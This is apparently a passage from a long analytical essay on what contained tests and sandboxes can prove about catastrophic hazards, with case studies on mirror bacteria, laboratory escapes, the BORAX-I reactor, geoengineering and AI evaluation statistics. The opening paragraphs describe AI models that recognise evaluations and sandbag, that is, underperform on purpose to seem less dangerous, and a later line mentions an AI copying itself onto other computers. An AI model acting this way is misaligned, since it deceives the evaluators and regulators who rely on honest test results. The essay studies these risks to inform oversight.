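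A model that recognizes a test of its abilities might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, to make itself look less dangerous. A success still proves that the model can do the task, but a failure could mean either that it can't or that it didn't try. METR's judgment in October relies on the models' limited abilities, so it matters a great deal whether their failures are genuine. Anthropic's claim that its models have no strong hidden abilities is meant to address this problem, but in the same report it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR had said a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the company's conclusions might be overconfident partly for this reason.

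To reduce the problem, testers can read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, as METR could with Mythos 5.1, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. They can also build tests from records of real work. This should help with everyday faults such as careless coding, because companies have plenty of real examples to copy. It helps least with the worst hazards, because nobody has records of real occasions on which an AI could have seized control of a power grid. Testers have to invent them, and these invented scenarios are probably among the easiest tests to recognise.

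## Mirror life: a case for not running the experiment

In the 1970s, NIH made the organisms people feared and kept them contained, and AI evaluators now do something similar with new models. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should take this approach with mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards such an organism.

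Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses only one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It would grow like its ordinary counterpart in a flask with suitable nutrients, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other living things.

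Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because too many parts would have to change at once. People would have to build one, and nobody has assembled a living cell, normal or mirror, from separate parts, according to Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*. The 2024 group thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and a common estimate is 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. At a Japanese meeting in 2025, a leading researcher on synthetic cells suggested that even 100 years might not be enough.

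### The argument for never making one

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) set out the case in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a *Science* paper accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Their argument has four premises.

First, the harm from mirror bacteria could be global. Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and would probably recognise mirror-image molecules poorly. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying in people, other animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

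No one has a mirror bacterium to study, so the evidence comes from mirror molecules and from comparisons. Cooper and Sweere point to inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. At least 40% of patients with two of these disorders die despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Michael Kay, a biochemist who co-wrote the *Science* article, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience. In the article, Kay and his co-authors wrote only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a large fraction of plant and animal species.

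The second premise is that nobody could undo the harm. A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system. Treating every forest and ocean would be impossible. Scientists might release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but the viruses would become scarce as the bacteria did, so some bacteria would probably survive.

Third, containment can fail. A laboratory could keep the bacteria in sealed rooms and make them depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as NIH required weakened bacteria in the 1970s. But people make mistakes, and bacteria evolve. Adamala and colleagues also distinguish safety from security, because once someone had made a weakened mirror bacterium, others could copy the work and leave out the safeguards. An exposure limit on the organism would not stop the spread of knowledge that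 one can be built, or of how to build it.

The last premise is that the benefits are available by other means. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs, and mirror bacteria might manufacture them cheaply. But chemists can already make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell. The World Health Organization reaches the same view in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

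Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. That evidence would have to come from research that doesn't involve making a mirror organism.

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes an older idea that mirror organisms would make unusually safe testing grounds, because they could not swap genes with natural life or live on most of its food. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). But the same incompatibility with natural life could also protect mirror bacteria from predators and immune systems. A regulator who had approved a test in 2019 because of this incompatibility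 might have misunderstood the main hazard.

### The record of laboratory escapes

The premise about containment is the easiest to check, because dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. Four well-known cases ended very differently:

| Year | Pathogen | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | H1N1 influenza | A strain very like one from the 1950s reappeared and spread worldwide, probably because of a laboratory accident or vaccine trial | It circulated until another flu strain displaced it in 2009 |
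| 1978 | Smallpox | A photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught it and died | Quarantine and vaccination |
| 2004 | SARS | Infections at an institute in Beijing led to nine cases and one death | Isolation and quarantine |
| 2007 | Foot-and-mouth disease | The virus leaked from a site at Pirbright, England, probably through faulty drains, and infected cattle | Slaughter and limits on moving animals |

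In the last three cases, officials could find the infected people or animals and stop them from spreading the disease. They would have no similar way to deal with a bacterium living in soil.

Cooper and Sweere cite a study that found roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents. That is fewer than two a year, but the true number is probably higher because laboratories miss or fail to report some cases. The count also can't be used to calculate a rate per laboratory, since it doesn't include how many laboratories were doing such work.

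In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, who later co-wrote the *Science* article on mirror life, estimated how often infections occurred in American laboratories at the second-highest safety level. Records showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. Data from one government institute suggested about one infection for every 100 years of full-time work by one person.

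The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, whose flu experiments had prompted the estimate, disagreed. He calculated that his own laboratory should have an infection that spreads to others less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is lower partly because he was estimating a rarer event and his laboratory had precautions that many others lacked. But he also multiplied the effects of several safeguards, which works only if they fail independently, and a careless worker or a bad manager can defeat several at once. The rate observed across many laboratories seems a better starting point, though it rests on only four infections.

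If ten laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 20 years, and each had a 0.2% chance per year of a worker becoming infected, the chance of at least one infection would be about 33% (1 − 0.998^200). Most infections might go no further, so suppose only one in 100 led to bacteria establishing themselves outside the laboratory. The risk over the 20 years would then be about 0.4%, which is very high for an event that might kill a large share of life on Earth. The one in 100 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Stricter laboratories might do better, but mirror infections might be harder to notice early, because fever and inflammation are immune responses, which mirror bacteria might trigger only weakly.

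The record supports the part of the third premise about accidents, but it doesn't show that a mirror bacterium would probably escape. The point about security is stronger because even a laboratory that never had an accident could show others that the organism was possible.

### Would they survive outside?

Some scientists doubt that an escaped mirror bacterium would survive long. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia in Japan where researchers discussed this. A theoretical physicist's intuition was that a single escaped organism would have almost no chance of survival. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, argued that mirror bacteria would find little suitable food and could not acquire useful genes from natural bacteria. If they lacked the genes to make some essential compounds, they would probably die out before evolving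 those genes.

Furusawa's argument is persuasive for a fragile cell with few genes, which is probably what scientists would make first. It is much weaker for a mirror copy of a hardy bacterium such as *E. coli*, which can make those compounds itself. *E. coli* can also live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and these are available in soil, fresh water and animals' bodies. Cooper and Sweere accept that mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than natural ones and that many might fail to establish themselves in new places, but they think slow growth could be enough if almost nothing killed the bacteria. A low chance of survival per organism is also less reassuring if a leak releases millions.

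The immune system may cope better with mirror bacteria than the *Science* article suggests. Zhu (2025), who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, notes that the sugar chains on bacteria are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore recognise a whole mirror bacterium more easily than a mirror protein alone.

Scientists can investigate much of this without making the organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or see how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, the reverse of the mismatch mirror bacteria would face. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) used computer models to examine whether existing drugs would bind to mirror bacteria. Such studies can't reproduce a whole ecosystem, but they could show that one of the main fears is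 mistaken. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check".

### Where research should stop

Zhu worries that early limits on the field could hold back useful research. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs, and he compares such limits to banning alternating current before cities had electricity. Some researchers in Japan pointed to the rules on genetically modified organisms, which they said had been hard to remove once in place.

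Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most mirror-molecule research, and Zhu also wants to prevent the creation of dangerous organisms, so their positions are more similar than they may appear. They differ most over the parts that would bring a mirror cell closer, especially the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell, and a mirror version could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. WHO says some scientists consider building one a red line. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified version since 2016.

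Zhu proposes a checkpoint when scientists first assemble a self-replicating cell from natural parts. He expects a mirror cell to be much harder to make, which would leave time to write rules. How much time would depend on how many mirror parts already existed. If laboratories had made most of them, governments might have only a few years. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that acting after the first successful experiment might be too late. It therefore seems sensible to ban now any attempt to make a mirror organism, and to decide separately about each important part.

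### What institutions decided

Scientists, advisory bodies and some funders have mostly supported not making mirror life:

- In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a conference at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.
- That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and a British government roundtable recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can replicate.
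- Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder went less far and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to agree on red lines.

These are recommendations and funding decisions, not laws. In February 2026, more than a year after the warning, Ireland found no sign of a moratorium. Anyone writing binding rules would also have to decide what counts as research towards mirror life. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist at Keio University, told one of the Japanese symposia that countries tend to keep rules soft for economic advantage, and that scientists who call for regulation should work out how to achieve it.

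Scientists also agree less than it can seem. In a 2025 essay for Think Global Health, two of the 38 scientists wrote that they knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. That September, Yoshihiro Shimizu, a leading Japanese researcher on synthetic cells, said at one of the symposia that he had considered creating mirror life a goal of his field and that the research should proceed if containment could guarantee safety. Most participants did not object to making fragile, controllable mirror cells. They had a professional interest in the research, as Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge, but they are also among the people most able to do it.

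### Why dangerous flu research got a different answer

Governments have been more willing to allow research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2011 Fouchier's team and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for.

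Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year from January 2012. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, in which applicants had to show that no safer method could answer the question as well. Officials later let some of the flu research resume in high-containment laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready.

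The best reason for treating flu research and mirror-life research differently is that flu viruses evolve by themselves. A dangerous strain might appear whether or not anyone makes it in a laboratory, so studying one could help people prepare. Mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them, so preparing for them is a poor reason to build them.

Cooper and Sweere also argue that a rare escape is a manageable risk with an ordinary pathogen but may not be with mirror bacteria. They are right about most ordinary pathogens, since outbreaks end and survivors usually gain some immunity. But "manageable" is too generous for a flu strain altered to spread easily and kill a large share of the people it infects. Such a strain might not threaten all of humanity, but it could kill many millions of people, and the 1977 flu shows that it may be impossible to contain after it escapes.

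Timing and vested interests probably explain some of the difference too. By 2011 flu researchers had laboratories, grants and results to defend. Hardly anyone's career depends on finishing a mirror bacterium, so few people would lose much from a ban today. Agreeing on a ban will be harder if companies come to rely on the last few steps before a mirror cell, as Collingridge would have predicted.

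## What a contained test can show about an existential-scale hazard

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria opposed making one even in a sealed laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a general reason for such caution two decades earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, because each disaster left survivors who could do better next time. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything goes wrong.

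The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error even for nuclear power. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a magazine dated a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, he wrote, "Without error there is no learning" (Wildavsky, 1979). Early versions of a machine are unreliable, and they become safer as people use them and find the faults. A society that allows only trials whose outcome it already knows can't do anything new, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed such a standard.

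Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than it seems. Wildavsky wanted people to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils and rely on their ability to recover from the rest. In *Searching for Safety*, he also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Bostrom rules out learning from the catastrophe itself but leaves open whether people can learn from smaller errors that come before it. A contained test is an attempt to produce such an error on purpose.

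### Four premises and sixteen conditions

The case for testing an existential-scale hazard in a sandbox needs four premises:

1. The hazard has causes that show up at small scale.
2. People can contain the test.
3. The result carries over to the real world.
4. Someone acts on it.

If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24% (0.7⁴). A failure of containment is also much worse than the other failures, because the test may then cause the catastrophe. If the cause doesn't show up, or nobody acts, the test wastes money and perhaps gives false comfort.

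In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) takes a position between Bostrom's and Wildavsky's. Drawing on Wildavsky and Collingridge, he argues that society should treat the introduction of a new technology as an experiment, and he adapts sixteen conditions for such experiments from medical research ethics. Experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor the experiment, contain its risks as far as reasonably possible, scale it up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, since requiring consent from every affected person would give each of them a veto.

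Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override. This flexibility suits a technology like Google Glass, one of his examples, but several of the conditions are unworkable or too weak for an existential-scale hazard. He wants people to be able to withdraw from an experiment, but nobody can withdraw from a pandemic. He wants harm to be reversible or, failing that, compensated, and neither is possible after human extinction. He requires containment only "as far as reasonably possible," which permits a dangerous test when even the best available laboratory isn't safe enough.

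He also avoids asking whether an experiment's benefits outweigh its risks, because people rarely know either well enough when a technology is new. That is a fair reason, but for the worst hazards somebody has to compare the risk of testing with the risk of not testing, even if the figures are rough.

### Effects that appear only at full scale

Stratospheric geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. It probably wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, but it is a clear example of a hazard that a small test could miss. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test its effect on the climate without effectively deploying it.

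Engineers could fly a plane into the stratosphere, test the nozzles and watch droplets form over a few hours. But a real cooling programme would keep adding sulphur to air that already held droplets. Theory predicts that the existing droplets would grow, and larger droplets cool the planet less effectively, so the programme would need more sulphur. To check this, scientists would need to spray into a lasting cloud, which they could not confine to one place.

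The weather would also hide the result of a small test. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C the next year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released roughly 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish their effects from ordinary variation. Robock's group thought a useful test would need a large dose for about a decade. In climate models, 5 million tonnes a year cooled the planet but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water supplies for more than two billion people.

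Running a smaller test for longer can compensate for its weaker signal, but the time needed rises faster than the dose falls. Halving the dose roughly halves the signal. If each year's weather is independent of the last, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so the test would have to last about four times as long, or 40 years instead of ten.

Other climate modellers argued in 2011 that a deployment below full scale could give meaningful results within a decade. They may be right that a smaller deployment would be enough, but it would still change the climate for everyone. The philosopher Martin Bunzl, one of Robock's co-authors, compares geoengineering with medicine in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'*. A doctor can try a vaccine on one person without endangering anyone else, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere".

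Such a test would also be hard to end. In the models, once the spraying stops, the climate warms much faster than it would have if nobody had started. Robock's group also expected the companies and workers involved to lobby for continuing.

Some existential-scale hazards have causes that researchers can observe in a laboratory. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Their experiment on caged mice revealed a change that might also make smallpox deadlier.

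### A reactor destroyed on purpose

Nuclear engineers in the early 1950s had to plan for accidents that nobody had seen. Many expected steam bubbles to make a water-cooled reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought boiling would shut the reactor down. The chain reaction depends on water to slow its neutrons, so it should die away as steam pushes water out of the core.

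He and Argonne's Walter Zinn built a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert to find out. The team ran more than 200 experiments over fourteen months and gradually raised the power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024). Each time, the reaction stopped before the fuel plates melted. The team then decided to push the reactor too far to see what would happen.

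The operators worked from a trailer half a mile away and kept everyone else about as far back. Zinn had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw American reactors, that the worst imaginable result was some weeks of decontamination at the site. On 21 July 1954 a meteorologist called off the test because the wind was blowing the wrong way. The next morning the team used springs to shoot a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the core.

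The explosion surprised Zinn. Dietrich reports in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that the team had expected the reactor to release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy, with melting in about 4% of the fuel plates. It released about 135, and most of the core melted. The pressure probably exceeded 10,000 pounds per square inch, and engineers had not expected the tank to survive much more than 1,000. The blast threw a one-tonne control mechanism about 30 feet into the air.

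The containment worked anyway. Fuel fragments landed within about 300 feet, and a later survey found no sign that much of the radioactive material had left the area. Half a mile away, radiation fell from more than 400 milliroentgens an hour to less than 1 within five minutes. About two hours after the test, the wind reversed and instruments at the site's central buildings recorded up to five times the normal background, but readings were normal again the next day.

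BORAX-I was safe to destroy mainly because it was far from anyone and held a fixed amount of fuel. Its fallout also dispersed and decayed on its own. The team could therefore badly underestimate the energy released and still face only a larger cleanup in the desert. A microbe that multiplies outside the laboratory, or an AI system that copies itself onto other computers, is not limited to the amount present at the start, so a modest error in predicting its behavior could let it spread indefinitely.

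Containment also depends on the people running the test. In November 1955 Zinn disconnected the automatic shutdown on another reactor at the same site to let it get hotter. An assistant misunderstood the operator's instruction and used a slow control rod instead of a fast one, and part of the core melted. Physical containment doesn't stop knowledge from spreading either. The Australian team soon published its mousepox results, and Bostrom doubts that open research in biology could contain such information, however dangerous it was.

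### Why the forecast was wrong

The BORAX-I team had based its forecast on what Dietrich calls very meagre data from 1953. In the gentler tests of 1954, the power took at least 14 milliseconds to grow 2.7-fold. In the last test it took 2.6 milliseconds, and the team had run no tests that year with a growth time between those two figures.

At that speed, heat has too little time to spread through a fuel plate. In the gentler tests, the middle of a plate should have been only a few per cent hotter than its surface before boiling began. In the last test, the calculated difference was more than a factor of two. Only the surface touches water and makes steam, so the middle could get much hotter before there was enough steam to stop the reaction.

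The energy fitted the trend from the gentler 1954 tests fairly well. The explosion was harder to explain because the temperatures were far outside the range the team had tested. Dietrich could not tell whether steam alone had caused it or whether molten aluminium had also reacted with the water.

Smaller steps might not have given much warning. A later programme in Idaho called SPERT pushed a similar reactor a little further in each test. *Report of the Spert I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes two tests that melted small parts of the core and produced nothing else unusual. The final test partly melted about 35% of the core and suddenly produced large pressures. A regulator who raised the limit after each test without an explosion would have approved the final test too.

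*Criticality Accidents*, a reproduced American government record, covers 28 years of the AEC's own operations and includes three planned power surges. All three released significantly more energy than expected, so BORAX-I was not a unique mistake. The record can't show whether planned tests usually exceed their forecasts, because a test that went as expected would not appear in a list of accidents.

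A result can also fail to carry over because what was tested differs from the hazard people fear. NIH fed mice weakened bacteria, but critics were worried about hardy ones. An AI model may behave better when it detects a test. The BORAX-I team did test the real hazard, excessive power in a water-cooled reactor, though its reactor was much smaller than a commercial plant's.

### How little a clean record proves

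Suppose a test ends without a single failure. If each of *n* independent trials has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were above this bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require them to use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

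| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Less than a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 8 years |

Even the last row might not be enough. If people used an AI system a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures every day. That may be tolerable if the failures are wrong restaurant recommendations, but not if they are working instructions for a biological weapon.

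The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that testers would notice a failure. Three million runs of one AI model on similar questions could all miss the same unusual attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model produces harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate. The tester tries 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test set, and sees no harmful answer. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, Kaur's formula cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability falls only to about 44%.

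Tests of this size are therefore quite good evidence about common harms, and Kaur criticises people who dismiss them altogether. But the tests are orders of magnitude too small to be good evidence about rare, catastrophic harms. If the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve its odds.

### Why mechanisms teach more than counts

A well-chosen test can replace thousands of ordinary trials. Kaur imagines an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack would be as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer, assuming a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack worked on safe models 85% of the time instead, even five failed attempts would be weaker evidence than that single failure.

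Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the mathematics. A tester can learn the real percentages only by trying the attack on some models already known to be dangerous and others known to be safe. Rowe and Martin made a similar check when they tested their viral DNA separately from the plasmids.

Knowing how a failure happens also lets people predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested. The 200 uneventful BORAX-I experiments gave little evidence about faster power surges. But once engineers knew that heat builds up in the middle of a fuel plate while steam forms at its surface, they could calculate what would happen in other designs. For example, heat takes roughly four times as long to spread through a plate twice as thick, so thicker plates should overheat in slower surges. Engineers would still need to check the calculation, but a few tests near the predicted limit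 could be enough.

People also need to understand a hazard's mechanism to know whether a long record without harm is relevant. Some physicists have speculated that a particle accelerator could set off a reaction that destroys the planet. Bostrom notes that cosmic rays already collide at far higher energy densities than the accelerators of 2002 could reach, without doing such damage. These collisions amount to a far longer series of trials than any laboratory could run. But he adds that something other than energy density might matter, in which case the collisions would not have tested the same conditions.

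Tests of mechanisms are limited to the mechanisms people have thought of. The polyoma experiment produced good evidence about infection but none about a gut bacterium that makes a toxin. Running many varied, realistic trials is still useful for finding failures that nobody had imagined, provided that the first such failure is survivable.

### A regulator with a decision to make

The reactor tests continued partly because the AEC wanted to put small reactors on university campuses and asked the Idaho engineers how far it could let students push them. The SPERT programme grew out of that request and ran until 1970. According to Idaho National Laboratory, its analysts sent their reports to the AEC and its safety committee, which set licensing requirements. The regulator had a decision to make before the tests began, and it could refuse a licence if the results were bad.

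A test is much less useful if the people who receive its results have no authority to stop the project. Most frontier AI testing has this weakness, because usually only the company can stop a release. People can also act on a result in the wrong way. If a regulator removes an effective safeguard because a test found no problems, the test will have increased the risk.

### Comparing the two risks

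Suppose that an escape during a test would be as bad as the catastrophe people hope to prevent. Let *e* be the chance of an escape, *p₀* the chance of a later catastrophe if nobody runs the test, and *p₁* that chance if somebody runs it safely. Then:

total risk with the test = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *p₁*

This is lower than *p₀* only if the test reduces the later risk by more than about *e*. In the following example, the test would reduce the later risk from 1% to 0.7%:

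| | Chance of escape | Later risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | 1% | 1% |
| Well-contained test | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Poorly contained test | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

A reduction of 0.3 percentage points is probably generous, since it depends on the other premises. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the cause shows up in the test, a 60% chance that the result then carries over, and a 50% chance that someone then acts on it. Suppose also that acting would halve the later risk. The expected reduction is:

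1% × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09%

A test would now reduce the total risk only if its chance of escape were below about 1 in 1,100, so even the well-contained test in the table would slightly increase the risk. The case for testing mirror bacteria is weaker still, because a test could reduce the risk very little unless someone else was likely to build them anyway.

For BORAX-I, by contrast, an escape from the test would have done far less harm than the accident the test helped to prevent. The team faced some weeks of cleaning up a desert, while utilities were about to build reactors near Chicago, Detroit and Boston. The team could therefore accept that the test was certain to destroy its reactor.

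The first atomic bomb test was at the opposite extreme. Some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first existential risk that humans created, although scientists now know that ignition was impossible. The test could not reduce this risk, because if a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, the test would do it, and if it couldn't, there was nothing to prevent. In the notation above, *e* equals *p₀* and *p₁* is zero, so the total risk is the same with or without the test. Only calculation or other evidence from before the test could have helped.

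The formula leaves out the technology's benefits. Wildavsky would object that refusing a test also has victims, such as the people a new drug would have saved. This is a serious objection, but the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh even a small risk of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 8 million lives, and Bostrom would also count future generations.

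The estimates may also be wrong, and when the estimated risk is very small, the chance of an error can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose engineers calculate that the chance of escape is one in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked something that makes the true chance 10%, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times their figure. The BORAX-I team got the energy badly wrong despite having real data, a simple machine and more than 200 earlier experiments. An estimate of *e* for a new organism or AI system deserves less confidence than the team's estimate did.

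Finally, the formula describes only one test. If 20 laboratories each ran a test with a 0.1% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 2%, though the later laboratories might learn little that the first few had not. Each laboratory would consider only its own 0.1% risk, so somebody would have to add up the risks across laboratories before approving the next test.

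## What the cases share, and what a sandbox for existential-scale hazards would look like

None of the seven cases was a sandbox for an existential-scale hazard, but together they supply most of the parts for one. They compare as follows:

| Case | Who could enter | Limit | Who monitored | Who could stop it | How it ended | What the regulator learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox, 2016 | Firms with a new service that needed a live test | Customers, under each firm's licence | FCA case officers | The FCA or the firm | Firm's exit report, then wider launch or closure | Which products worked, and that banks were refusing accounts |
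| Digital Securities Sandbox | Firms that wanted to run a depository | Value of securities, per firm and overall | Bank of England and FCA | The same regulators | Full authorisation or closure | Very little so far |
| European AI sandboxes, with Britain's AI Airlock | Volunteers | Set case by case | National authorities; in the Airlock, mainly developers | National authorities | Exit report, often confidential in the EU | How to explain the AI Act (Spain); how medical AI fails (Airlock) |
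| Utah's prescription pilot | A company that needed a waiver | 250 patients, then 1,000, then no ceiling | The company's doctors, reporting to the state | The state | Contract still running | Flaws in the company's terms and drug list, mostly through outside scrutiny |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists whose plans passed review | 10 litres, with containment matched to risk | Local committees and NIH | NIH, through its grants | Looser rules for whole classes of experiment | Weakened bacteria did not infect mice with the virus they carried |
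| Frontier AI testing | Developers that agreed | Often only testers, but the company may already use the model | Institutes and invited evaluators | Usually only the developer | A report, then release | Some of what models can do, but not the upper limit |
| Mirror life | Nobody | No mirror organisms | Nobody in particular | Funders, by refusing money | No end date | Nothing from the organism, some evidence from mirror molecules |

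The sandboxes that governments set up to help firms taught regulators mostly about small, familiar hazards. The FCA saw how a swing in a digital currency's price could spoil a money transfer, and Utah's office found a clause that ruled out malpractice claims. Neither had set out to find the worst thing the product could do. Regulators learned more about failure when the work began with a question about it. Britain's medicines regulator chose products for the Airlock by the regulatory problem each raised, and NIH's virologists built a version of the organism that people feared.

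Seven cases can't prove that the purpose made the difference. A savings app has few hidden dangers, so even a regulator looking hard for hazards might have found little. These cases are also better documented than most sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide in January 2025, including 31 national ones designed for AI. It warns that a lack of clear public reporting on results can undermine trust in sandboxes. Some of them may have found serious hazards without publishing the findings.

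The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a sandbox in 2019 and let the policy expire in September 2022. According to *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024), the bureau's new leaders had decided that the policy did not advance innovation that benefits consumers and that it fell short on transparency. By then, Republicans mostly favoured sandboxes and Democrats often opposed them, so the decision was probably partly political.

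The power to stop a test was weakest in the cases where the possible harm was greatest. The FCA can close a payment firm because the firm needs a licence, but frontier AI developers mostly don't need permission from anyone. The FCA could build its sandbox largely from powers it already had, but a sandbox for the worst hazards would therefore need new legal powers.

A sandbox is also only one way for regulators to learn. *MARLA* (2026) lists others in the EU's AI Act, including reports of serious incidents, monitoring of products after sale and inspections by market authorities. Regulators may well learn more about common harms from these, because they cover products whose makers never volunteered for a test. But much of their evidence comes after people have started using a product, which could be too late for an existential-scale hazard.

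### Proposals to build on

Truby, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* that sandboxes should complement strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if nobody can show they were careless. They fear that strict liability alone would discourage AI developers, especially small ones. Supervised testing would give developers a safer way to start while keeping them liable for any damage.

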